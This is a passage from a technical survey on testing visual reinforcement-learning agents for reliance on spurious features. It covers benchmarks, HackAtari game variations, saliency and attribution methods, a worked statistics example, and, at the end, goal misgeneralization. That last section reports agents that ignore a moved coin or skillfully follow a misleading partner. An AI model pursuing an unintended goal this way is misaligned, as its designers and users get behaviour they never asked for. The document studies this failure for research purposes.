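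The choice of checkpoint (a version of the agent saved during training) affects all of these numbers. For each run and each measure, the researchers took the highest value at any checkpoint, separately for the training and test settings. They did this because they wanted to know whether a method can close the gap at all, and transfer may peak at a different time in each run. But the two values can come from different checkpoints, so there may be no single agent with both scores. Someone who picks the checkpoint that does best in training will get at most the reported test score, and often less, so for them the losses in the table are minimum estimates.

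### What the other benchmarks are for

In the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark of Hansen and Wang, the source of the opening walker example, agents train in a single scene and are then tested with changed colors or video backgrounds. Using only one training scene makes the benchmark simple to use and its results easy to compare, but it doesn't test how well agents learn with distractors present. Hansen and Wang also tested their agents on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube to a target, where they also varied the camera, lighting and textures.

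Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *RL-ViGen* because they were concerned that researchers were fitting their methods to a few narrow benchmarks. It covers locomotion, tabletop manipulation, driving, indoor navigation and control of a robotic hand, with tests that change appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure or the robot's body. They ran eight algorithms in a shared framework, and none was best everywhere. An algorithm with an encoder pretrained on photographs did best in indoor navigation. In driving, where weather and darkness change the amount of fine detail, the best algorithm altered the frequencies in its training images. Another, which uses saliency maps, coped best with large camera changes but did poorly in first-person navigation. No algorithm handled new road layouts or a different robot arm well. Those two tests change the task itself as well as its appearance,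 so failing them is not evidence that an agent relies on a spurious visual feature.

*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) provides data for training agents from recordings instead of letting them explore. Each dataset contains a million steps, and the datasets vary in the skill of the player and in whether distractors are absent, static or dynamic. The tasks include walking, running and guiding a four-legged robot through a maze. Each image is paired with the simulator's true state, so researchers can train one policy on images and another on states, then compare them to measure how much performance is lost in perception.

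This difference was minimal without distractors and large with dynamic ones. Ortiz and colleagues also tested four methods of training the encoder before the policy. None did better than plain behavioral cloning, which trains the whole network to copy the recorded actions. But with only 20 expert episodes, pretraining the encoder on plentiful recordings of weaker players improved the result. The pretrained encoders stayed frozen while the policy learned, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from training them further.

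*Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2024) is useful for a different question, because its images are part of the task rather than distractors. It cuts a photograph into the tiles of a sliding puzzle, and the agent has to restore the picture. A larger pool of training photographs makes perception harder while the moves stay the same. PPO failed to learn with 20 photographs and SAC with 50. Agents solved almost no puzzles made from photographs they had never seen, even after training on up to 100. The paper lists its use of five runs per setting as a limitation, but a success rate near zero leaves little doubt that the agents failed on new photographs.

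This need not contradict KAGE-Bench, where agents trained on three background images lost no performance on a fourth. A platform agent can ignore the background, while a puzzle agent must work out from the photograph where each tile belongs. Training on more images may teach an agent to ignore them without teaching it to interpret new ones.

### A test protocol

The steps below apply to any control agent whose images the tester can change. They need little compute in a simulator like KAGE-Bench's, where one training run with all its tests took about an hour and a half on a single graphics processor.

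1. Collect reference scores. Test the agent in its training scene, train a second agent directly in the changed scene, and train or write a blind one. The second agent shows whether the changed image still contains enough information, so you don't blame your agent for something no agent could see. The blind one keeps you from mistaking free reward for skill. Yuan and colleagues saw a case of this in driving, where DrQ seemed to transfer fairly well. They suspected that it had settled on the same distribution of actions for every image.

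2. Change one factor at a time, at several strengths. For most control tasks this means the background, object colors, lighting, camera and the look of the robot. If two factors change together, you may choose a remedy for the wrong one. If you test only one strength, the factor that looks most harmful may just be the one you changed most. For a test of learning with distractors present, use color videos, since grayscale ones add little difficulty.

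3. Then combine the factors at strengths the agent handled separately. With background, color and camera there are three pairs and one combination of all three. Passing the separate tests is no guarantee here, as the drop from an expected 361 to 270 shows.

4. Divide the videos into three groups, for training, for choosing between methods, and for the final test. Stone and colleagues kept 30 videos out of training for this purpose. Without new videos, an agent that has memorized the old ones looks robust. Without a separate final group, you may choose the method that happens to suit your test videos.

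5. Train about ten agents from different random seeds, and look at each one. In KAGE-Bench, all nine filter tests list the same unfiltered training setting, yet the average training success of ten runs ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. The standard errors suggest that most runs either mastered the game or failed completely. If four out of five runs succeed, a set of five will contain no failure about a third of the time, and you would conclude that training is reliable. Count a run that failed in training as a failure to learn, whatever its gap.

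6. Record success, partial progress and return. Distance alone would have hidden the failure on red platforms, and success alone would have favored the policy that jumps all the time. If success has a strict threshold, also check how narrowly the agent missed it.

7. Fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before you run the final test. Ortiz and colleagues tested each agent 20 times during training, over 30 episodes each time, and reported the best result. Suppose an agent's skill never changed over those 20 tests and its returns had a standard deviation of 100 between episodes. The best of the 20 averages would still be about 34 points too high, purely by chance. Choose the checkpoint on the training scene or on the second group of videos, and then test that one agent in every condition.

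## Testing Atari agents with small changes to the games

The control tests above changed how a task looks but not the task itself. In Atari games, researchers also change how the game plays, for example by stopping an opponent from moving. These changes can expose an agent's reliance on parts of the game itself, such as an opponent's paddle, which no background test would reveal. But the results are harder to interpret, because a changed game may require different skills.

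### Early tests

Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, was an early test case. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues moved the paddle slightly and added an unbreakable wall. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, kept the rules and drew extra shapes over the background. Agents that had mastered the ordinary game did badly in both studies.

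In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They made small changes, such as removing an enemy, and found that the agent chose poor actions in situations only slightly different from familiar ones. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used the alternative modes and difficulty settings that come with many Atari games. Agents trained in the default mode transferred poorly to the others. Some of these modes are harder than the default, though, so a lower score there doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned the wrong thing.

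### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players return a ball with paddles that move up and down, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. It does this even while the ball is moving away, so the height of its paddle is nearly always a good estimate of the ball's height.

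Suppose the ball leaves the opponent's side at height 40 and arrives at the agent's side at height 100. The opponent's paddle follows the ball to about 100, so an agent that copies that paddle's height will be in the right place even if it ignores the ball.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that agents rely on the opponent in this way and fail when it is hidden or behaves differently. Saliency maps did not reveal the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles (the next section explains the limits of these maps).

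*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a repeatable test called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits the ball back. In the example, the paddle stays at 40, so an agent that copies it waits at 40 and misses the ball by 60. The agent needs the same skill as before, and the opponent is no stronger.

PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. A random agent scores about −20. PPO agents trained directly against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the image still contains enough information to learn to play the altered game well.

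This test gives better evidence of reliance than most in this field because it changes only how the opponent's paddle behaves while the ball approaches. The ball, the colors and the agent's own paddle all look and behave as before, so the agent's actions must depend on the opponent's paddle in some way. The score alone doesn't show whether the agent copies that paddle's height or is confused by an unusual arrangement of the two paddles.

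### Editing the game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari edits their working memory while they run. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, ten memory cells hold the colors of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. The right cell can be hard to find. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, but the game overwrites any change to one of them at the next step, so only the other can control the paddle.

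The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games. By May 2025, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* appeared, it had grown to 224 variations of 33 games. That paper tested agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames (40 million for some of the object-centric agents) on 32 variations of 17 games, without further training. The count of 32 comes from the paper's full list, although the main text once gives it as 30. At each step there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the previous action, so an agent couldn't succeed by replaying a memorized sequence of moves.

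The table shows scores on the original game, then on the variation, for seven of the 32. DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. C51 predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of their average, and i-DQN trains a chain of value functions, each providing the target for the next. IMPALA here refers to a complete training algorithm that collects experience with many copies of the agent. The network of the same name comes from that algorithm. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

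| Game and change | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: agent's fighter is red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 96 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 259 → 103 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 259 → 8 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | not tested | 3,225 → 1,037 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
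| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 19 → −18 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| StarGunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 31,894 → 24,856 | 55,411 → 68,684 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Every algorithm did worse on average across the variations, but IMPALA kept most of its Pong score, so training on ordinary Pong doesn't always produce an agent that depends on the opponent's paddle. IMPALA still averaged above expert human level on the altered games, yet it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people. They suggest that its architecture or training method may help. The comparison can't separate the two, partly because the description of the PPO agents is inconsistent about whether they used the same kind of network as IMPALA.

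Object-centric agents, which receive objects or their outlines instead of the full image, were largely unaffected by color changes. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees built on object properties, were the most stable, losing less than 30% of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most rule changes caused large losses for object-centric agents, including those that used OCCAM, which masks out the background (explained with the masking methods).

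### Why test easier games?

The problem with Farebrother's game modes was that a harder game lowers any player's score. The 2025 researchers therefore looked for changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder. A player who has learned the intended skills should do as well as before, so a lower score would point to a fault in what the player learned.

To check that the variations were easier, they recruited people online and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person practiced the original version of one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a first test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose in 13 games, strongly in 11 of them. In Kangaroo, the average rose from 460 to 2,431 when the enemies were removed. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The researchers suggest that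 Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned routes that didn't work in the new maze.

The study is good evidence that people can handle most of these changes, but the changes probably helped them less than the results suggest. Everyone played the variation last, after 25 to 30 minutes of practice, which may explain part of the improvement. In at least one game, the instructions also told players what had changed. Freeway players read that all cars had stopped, a hint the agents didn't get. The averages are also imprecise because only about eight or nine people played each game.

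The comparison between people and agents also depends on how the researchers measure it. They use the change in each player's score relative to its original advantage over random play. By this measure, people improved by 55% in Pong with a lazy opponent, while PPO lost 85%. But people went from −15.2 to −12.2, and PPO went from 18 to −15. They ended up with similar scores, and PPO could lose more because it started with a much higher score.

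A change that makes a game easier for people can make it harder for an agent that learns from rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey and earns points along the way, including for punching monkeys. Without enemies, a person can just walk to the joey, but an agent that has mostly learned to punch monkeys loses its main source of points. Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO from the start on Kangaroo without enemies, and it scored zero. The same happened in Donkey Kong without barrels. These agents trained for only 10 million frames, so longer training might have helped. Still, when an agent trained on the altered game also fails, the original agent's failure is not good evidence that it learned a shortcut. The original agent may never have learned to reach the joey, because other rewards were easier to find.

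### Changes of appearance and changes of rules

When only the appearance changes, any drop in score must come from the image, as in KAGE-Bench. In the two Breakout rows, the effect depends on which objects change color. PPO did as well as before when all the bricks were red, so it did not depend on their usual colors. It lost almost all of its score when the paddle and ball were red. Because the paddle and ball are essential to the game, PPO seems to have failed to recognize them in a new color rather than relied on an irrelevant object.

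The agents may not have received enough information to play the recolored games well. PPO's input was a grayscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, so a red fighter that stands out to a person might be hard for the agent to distinguish from the floor of the boxing ring. Good human scores therefore don't show whether the agent's input was sufficient, but training a second agent on the recolored game would. Delfosse and colleagues did this for Freeway with cars of a single color. PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when the colors changed, while PPO trained with the new colors reached 32.7, so the image was sufficient in that case.

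One StarGunner variation is closer to a background test because it removes the mountains from the scenery. i-DQN's score fell from 55,411 to 9,726, while IMPALA's rose slightly. The drop shows that i-DQN was sensitive to the mountains, but not that it used them as a cue.

Moving the shields in Space Invaders is a less clear test of sensitivity to distractors. People may not notice a three-pixel shift, but the shields block shots, so their position is part of the task state. A player who shoots past the edge of a shield may have to stand somewhere slightly different. This difference is probably too small to explain why DQN lost about 90% of its score. PPO's loss was within the uncertainty of the measurements.

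Rule changes usually provide less evidence about visual features. When the cars in Freeway stop, they still look the same, but waiting no longer helps the agent. Even an agent that sees every car correctly can fail because it never learned to steer around a stationary one. LazyEnemy is more informative than most rule changes because it alters the behavior of an object that the agent can safely ignore while the ball approaches.

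### Shortcuts or unfamiliar images?

The researchers conclude from the 2025 tests that agents "consistently" learn shortcuts. But as with the robot arm and the unseen video, the network may just respond badly to unfamiliar images, and most of the score drops fit either explanation.

Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) independently repeated part of the test in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. They tried 25 color combinations in Breakout, pairing five paddle colors with five brick colors. Ordinary PPO averaged 12 to 14 points, compared with about 404 in published results for PPO on the normal game. This supports the finding that recoloring can ruin an agent's performance. But the paddle's color barely changed these averages, even though a black paddle should be invisible against Breakout's black background, so it is unclear what the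 agents were responding to.

Another agent used encoders that had learned from recorded frames, without any reward, and stayed fixed while the policy trained. It scored about 45 in recolored Breakout, better than PPO but far below its normal score of 346 or more. Against the lazy Pong opponent it averaged 13.6, even though its policy had trained on ordinary Pong, where copying the opponent's paddle would have worked as well as it does for PPO. It may have done better than PPO because its encoders were trained to find and follow objects, which made the ball's position easier to use.

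In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), from the Darmstadt group that created HackAtari, trained PPO on images for 40 million frames and tested it on HackAtari variations of ten games. Surprisingly, its performance fell by only 7%, while two object-centric agents that received each object's exact screen coordinates lost 30% and 62%, so object-based input does not guarantee robustness.

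The 7% figure doesn't refute the earlier results, because the new study used a different training time and selection of games, and measured scores relative to the lowest possible return instead of random play. It also reported an interquartile mean, which could hide a complete collapse in two of the ten games. But the figure does show that the size of the average loss depends heavily on these choices, which is hard to reconcile with agents failing consistently.

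The same study found a much larger loss from a simpler change. Derstroff and colleagues shifted the game picture by trimming part of its empty border, without cutting off any of the game, and PPO lost 88%. In a shifted Pong image, the opponent's paddle would still track the ball, so an agent that relied on this relationship could still use it. Performance can therefore drop sharply even when the relationships between objects stay the same. The agents had apparently learned responses tied to absolute screen positions, a serious weakness but a different one from following the wrong object.

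"Consistently" is therefore too strong. In the tests, agents often fail after changes that people handle easily, but the evidence that they rely on a specific spurious feature is strong only in Pong, for some algorithms. Testers can strengthen such evidence by recording where the agent goes as well as its score. If a Pong agent copies its opponent, its paddle should end up near the height of the frozen paddle, while a merely confused agent should miss without that pattern. Testers can also make an equally unusual change that leaves the suspected cue intact, such as recoloring the opponent's paddle while it continues to track the ball. If recoloring lowers the score as much as freezing does, the drop after freezing is weak evidence that the agent was using the height of the opponent's paddle.

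## Finding which feature the agent uses

The lazy opponent in Pong makes a good test because researchers already suspected the opponent's paddle. More often, a tester knows only that the return drops when the scene changes, and must search everything on the screen for the cause. Testers usually use saliency maps to find candidate features. Confirming a candidate requires changing that feature and watching what the agent does.

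### What a saliency map measures

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the image, measured how much the network's output changed, and repeated this across the image. If I is the original image and B is a blurred copy of it, the altered image is

I′ = (1 − M) ⊙ I + M ⊙ B.

The mask M is largest at the chosen point and fades out over several pixels, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. I′ is therefore blurred near the point and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of the point is

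S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u(I) lists the network's raw scores for the actions, before it converts them to probabilities. A separate map for the value function uses half the squared change in predicted value. The researchers computed S at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 image.

The method was tested on agents with a known shortcut. These agents learned to copy an expert, and a few pixels at the top of each image revealed the expert's preferred action. Control agents saw random values in the same place. Both groups scored at or above human level and appeared to play alike, but their maps were clearly different in all three games. A map can therefore expose a cue that is small, separate from the rest of the image and sufficient by itself for choosing an action.

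A bright region shows that the output is sensitive to blurring there, but the policy may be unaffected. Suppose the scores for up, stay and down are 2, 0 and −1, and a blur raises each of them by 1. Then S = ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, yet the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The map also doesn't show which property of the patch matters. A bright paddle could mean that the agent uses its height, its color or its distance from the ball.

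A dark region doesn't show that the agent ignores a feature either. Blurring a plain black background leaves it plain black, so this method can miss reliance on background color. If two features carry the same information, the agent can still use one when the other is blurred. Memory can also hide the agent's reliance on a feature. In one Pong example, the map was dark over the approaching ball, and Greydanus and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. But they blurred only the current image, and their agent had a memory, so it could have inferred the ball's position from earlier images.

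### Testing the claims that people draw from maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could edit the game state directly. Editing the state, unlike blurring the image, produces images that the game could render.

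In Breakout, the map was bright over a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims for the gap. If so, the gap should stay about as bright when the whole brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, the gap became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, so its brightness depended heavily on its location.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly varied. In another test, enemies near the player had seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching for collisions. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player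 and its brightness was between −0.06 and 0.04.

The map partly succeeded with the Amidar score, since the score was bright and changing it did harm the agent's performance. But the map couldn't show how the agent used the score, or which changes would do the most harm. The enemy test shows that brightness is a poor measure of whether the agent avoids enemies, but not that the agent ignores them. Three hypotheses in two games can't establish how often such claims are wrong, but they support the conclusion of Atrey and colleagues that maps are for exploring, and that an explanation needs its own test.

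### Tracking attention during training

A map describes one image. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, turned maps into numbers that a tester can follow through training. Their metrics, called ATOMs, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output backward among the neurons of each layer until every pixel has a share. The attention on an object o is

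h(o) = average over images of Σₖ Rₖ · Rₖ(o),

where Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k to the output, and Rₖ(o) is the relevance of the object's pixels to that neuron.

Researchers trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. One version had a second ball that never affected the reward, but its agents still paid some attention to that ball. To test whether this attention affected behavior, the researchers sent both balls toward the agent at the same moment, too far apart for it to hit both. The agents sometimes went for the worthless ball, and across the three versions, their preferences between the balls matched the attention they paid to each.

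*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), found that attention in these games went first to the displayed scores, then to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle, at about the time performance improved. A cue that looks important early in training may therefore not matter to the finished agent.

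The same study trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout. DQN and a variant of it ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C, another actor-critic algorithm. When the bricks changed color, DQN and its variant lost nearly all of their reward, while PPO and A2C lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of them. Maps should be used this way, to make a prediction that is then tested with a direct change and a control. The effect may not be as large in other settings, though. In the HackAtari tests described earlier, DQN scored slightly higher when all the bricks were red, so the result probably depends on the new color or on details of training.

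The metrics require someone to label the objects in advance. They can't find a cue that nobody listed, and they don't capture relations such as the distance between two objects.

### Editing a feature out of the network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for features inside the network instead of in the image. They trained a PPO agent on CoinRun, where the character has to avoid hazards and reach a coin at the end of a generated level. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

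To see what influenced the predicted value, they used attribution, which divides an output among the activations of a hidden layer. If a is the list of activations and F is the rest of the network up to the value, then

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα.

The method raises all activations gradually from zero and records how much each contributes to the value along the way. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). The researchers then combined the layer's channels into a few features and found some that responded to coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

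They tested these labels by editing the network. If v is the direction in activation space that represents buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² (where I is the identity matrix) removes the component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. They built this multiplication into the next layer's weights and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each hazard.

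| Version of the agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly affected the intended hazard, which is much stronger evidence than a colored map. The increase in the last column may be because enemies can change direction. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% as many additional failures as this did, so the agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A tester who removes one internal feature and sees little change can't conclude that the agent ignores the object.

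Attribution can also be misleading when features appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a CoinRun level. If the predicted value should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In the second case, the wall's negative attribution would not mean that walls predict lower reward.

### The diversity hypothesis

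Hilton and colleagues could interpret an agent's features only when it had trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise if, and only if, training is varied enough at the relevant level of description. They reasoned that training does not favor general features when memorized ones work just as well. CoinRun varies the positions of objects, and they found interpretable features mainly in the layer that locates objects.

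To test this, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of the features made sense, and the table shows the average of their results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong overall, but between 100 and 1,000 levels the agents transferred better without becoming easier to interpret. The judgments were also subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had been trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

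There seems to have been no direct test since, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The agent trained on 100 levels used background objects and apparently memorized how many steps remained. This fits what Raileanu and Fergus later saw in Ninja and supports the link between few levels and memorized features. But Garcin and colleagues reduced the level information in the policy's features by separating the networks, without adding levels, so level variety isn't the only influence. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that the algorithm matters too. In its CoinRun maps, a curiosity-driven agent came to focus on platform edges and collectibles while DQN's maps stayed diffuse, although this comparison relies on visual inspection. Unreadable features give a tester reason to suspect memorization, but they don't identify the cue the agent uses.

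### Concepts and causal tests

Another approach starts from a concept, such as "the timer shows more than 30", and checks whether the network represents it. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such probes on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes detect correlations, not causes, so the agent may encode the timer without using it.

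Some recent studies therefore add an intervention. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified a neuron that was active when a simulated lunar lander was on the right. Moving the lander to the left switched the neuron off and changed the agent's choice of engine. But a lander in a different place may need a different engine, so any competent agent could respond this way. Changing the neuron while leaving the lander in place would better test the neuron's role.

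*Prism* (2026) tests whether changing a feature changes the agent's move. Its agents play the board game Go by assigning each position to one of a set of learned concepts and choosing a move from that concept. Replacing the concept while keeping the position changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In a second test, the researchers played random legal moves whenever a given concept was active. Doing this for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while doing it for one active in 15.4% lowered it by 48.2 points. How often a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent depends on it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a misdiagnosis in robotics, where a method that compared failed and successful states attributed failures to a stacked book when the background color had caused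 them.

### A procedure for locating the feature

The arm in front of a television, with a clip that restarts every episode, can serve as the example again.

1. List the candidate features. Use saliency maps, but also look for anything in the training images that correlates with reward or time, since a map can miss it. For the arm, the list might contain the television picture, the flashing lights and the arm's shadow.

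2. Hide each one. Cover the television with a plain patch, and for comparison cover an equally large piece of wall. If only the television matters, the agent may rely on it, or the patch may confuse the agent more there. If nothing changes, hide features that carry the same information together, because the agent may be switching between them.

3. Swap each one between states. Show the television picture from step 40 while the arm is at step 5. Like starting the clip at a random point, this keeps every picture familiar, so a drop in return is good evidence of reliance. The evidence is better still if the arm behaves as though it were at step 40, for example by stopping early. Don't swap anything that belongs to the task state, such as the target disc, because a good agent should respond to that.

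4. Train a new agent on the candidate alone. If it does well, the cue is sufficient, as the scoreboard was in Sonic. If it fails, the cue can't explain the original agent's performance by itself, but the agent may still combine it with something else.

5. Train another agent with the candidate removed. If it does as well in the training scene and better in changed scenes, the original agent didn't need the feature and was probably worse off for using it. If it does worse in training, the feature may carry information that the task requires.

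6. Repeat all of this with about ten random seeds, since agents with the same training can learn different cues.

Only steps 2 and 3 test the agent you already have. Steps 4 and 5 show what an agent could learn from the same images. To confirm that the agent relies on a feature, you need to see that swapping it lowers performance clearly more than a comparable swap of another feature, in most seeds. To rule out reliance for practical purposes, you need the likely drop in performance from hiding and swapping the feature to be smaller than any drop you care about, including when you hide duplicate features together. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough to rule it out.

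### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A tester runs one trained arm for 50 episodes in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 820 | 120 |
| Television picture swapped | 640 | 150 |
| Flashing lights swapped | 800 | 130 |

Swapping the television costs 820 − 640 = 180 points. The standard error of this difference is

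√(120²/50 + 150²/50) = √(288 + 450) ≈ 27.2,

and the 95% confidence interval is

180 ± 1.96 × 27.2 ≈ 180 ± 53, or 127 to 233.

The interval is far from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. With five episodes per condition and the same means and standard deviations, the interval would run from about −20 to 380, using the larger multiplier of 2.33 that small samples need. This range includes zero, so the tester could not tell the effect from noise.

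Perhaps any swap disturbs the agent, so the tester also compares the two swaps with each other. The television costs 160 points more than the lights, with an interval of

160 ± 1.96 × √(450 + 338) ≈ 160 ± 55, or 105 to 215.

The agent therefore depends on the television in particular.

For the lights, the loss is 20 points with an interval of −29 to 69. If the tester decided in advance that losses under 50 don't matter, this result neither confirms nor rules out a harmful effect. With 200 episodes per condition and the same results, the interval would shrink to about −5 to 45, which would rule out a harmful effect for this test. Testing more features also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten irrelevant features and independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the tester should use new episodes to retest any feature that stands out.

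These intervals describe one trained arm. To say something about the training method, the tester measures the loss separately for each of ten arms. If the average loss is 150 with a standard deviation of 90 between arms, the interval is

150 ± 2.26 × 90/√10 ≈ 150 ± 64, or 86 to 214.

Running more episodes per arm would make the estimate of each arm's loss more precise, but measuring how much the losses vary between training runs requires more arms.

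## Telling a perceptual failure from a wrongly learned goal

We can know that an agent relies on a feature without knowing what kind of failure the feature causes. In a new room, the robot arm may jerk around without reaching anything, or it may reach smoothly and precisely for a red cup instead of the target disc. Both failures can give equally low returns, but the arm that reaches for the cup has kept its skills.

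Reaching for the cup is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. The arm's jerking is a capability failure. Capability failures are not always perceptual, as the example of Freeway with stationary cars showed.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. One used CoinRun, the platform game from the previous section. In the version described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), only the coin gives reward, and it always lies at the far right of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, then put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged the hazards and ran to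 the right end, but generally ignored the coin.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often this happens when the coin is invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this baseline, which suggests that it had some influence. In a replication with a different training algorithm, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. (This is not the group behind the digit-and-photograph experiments.)

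The 100,000 training levels varied the terrain and the hazards, which made the agents competent, but the coin was always in the same place. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents ran past the coin far less often. In the replication, training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere in the level.

### What counts as a wrong goal

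Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where an agent has the abilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behavior fits some other goal. They count an agent as able to do a task if it can be trained to do it well with much less training than learning it from scratch would take. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

In their clearest contrast, the researchers tested one agent under two changes. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world and has to visit colored spheres in the right order, which a partner often shows it during training. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully and was repeatedly penalized. It scored far below a random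 policy, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received.

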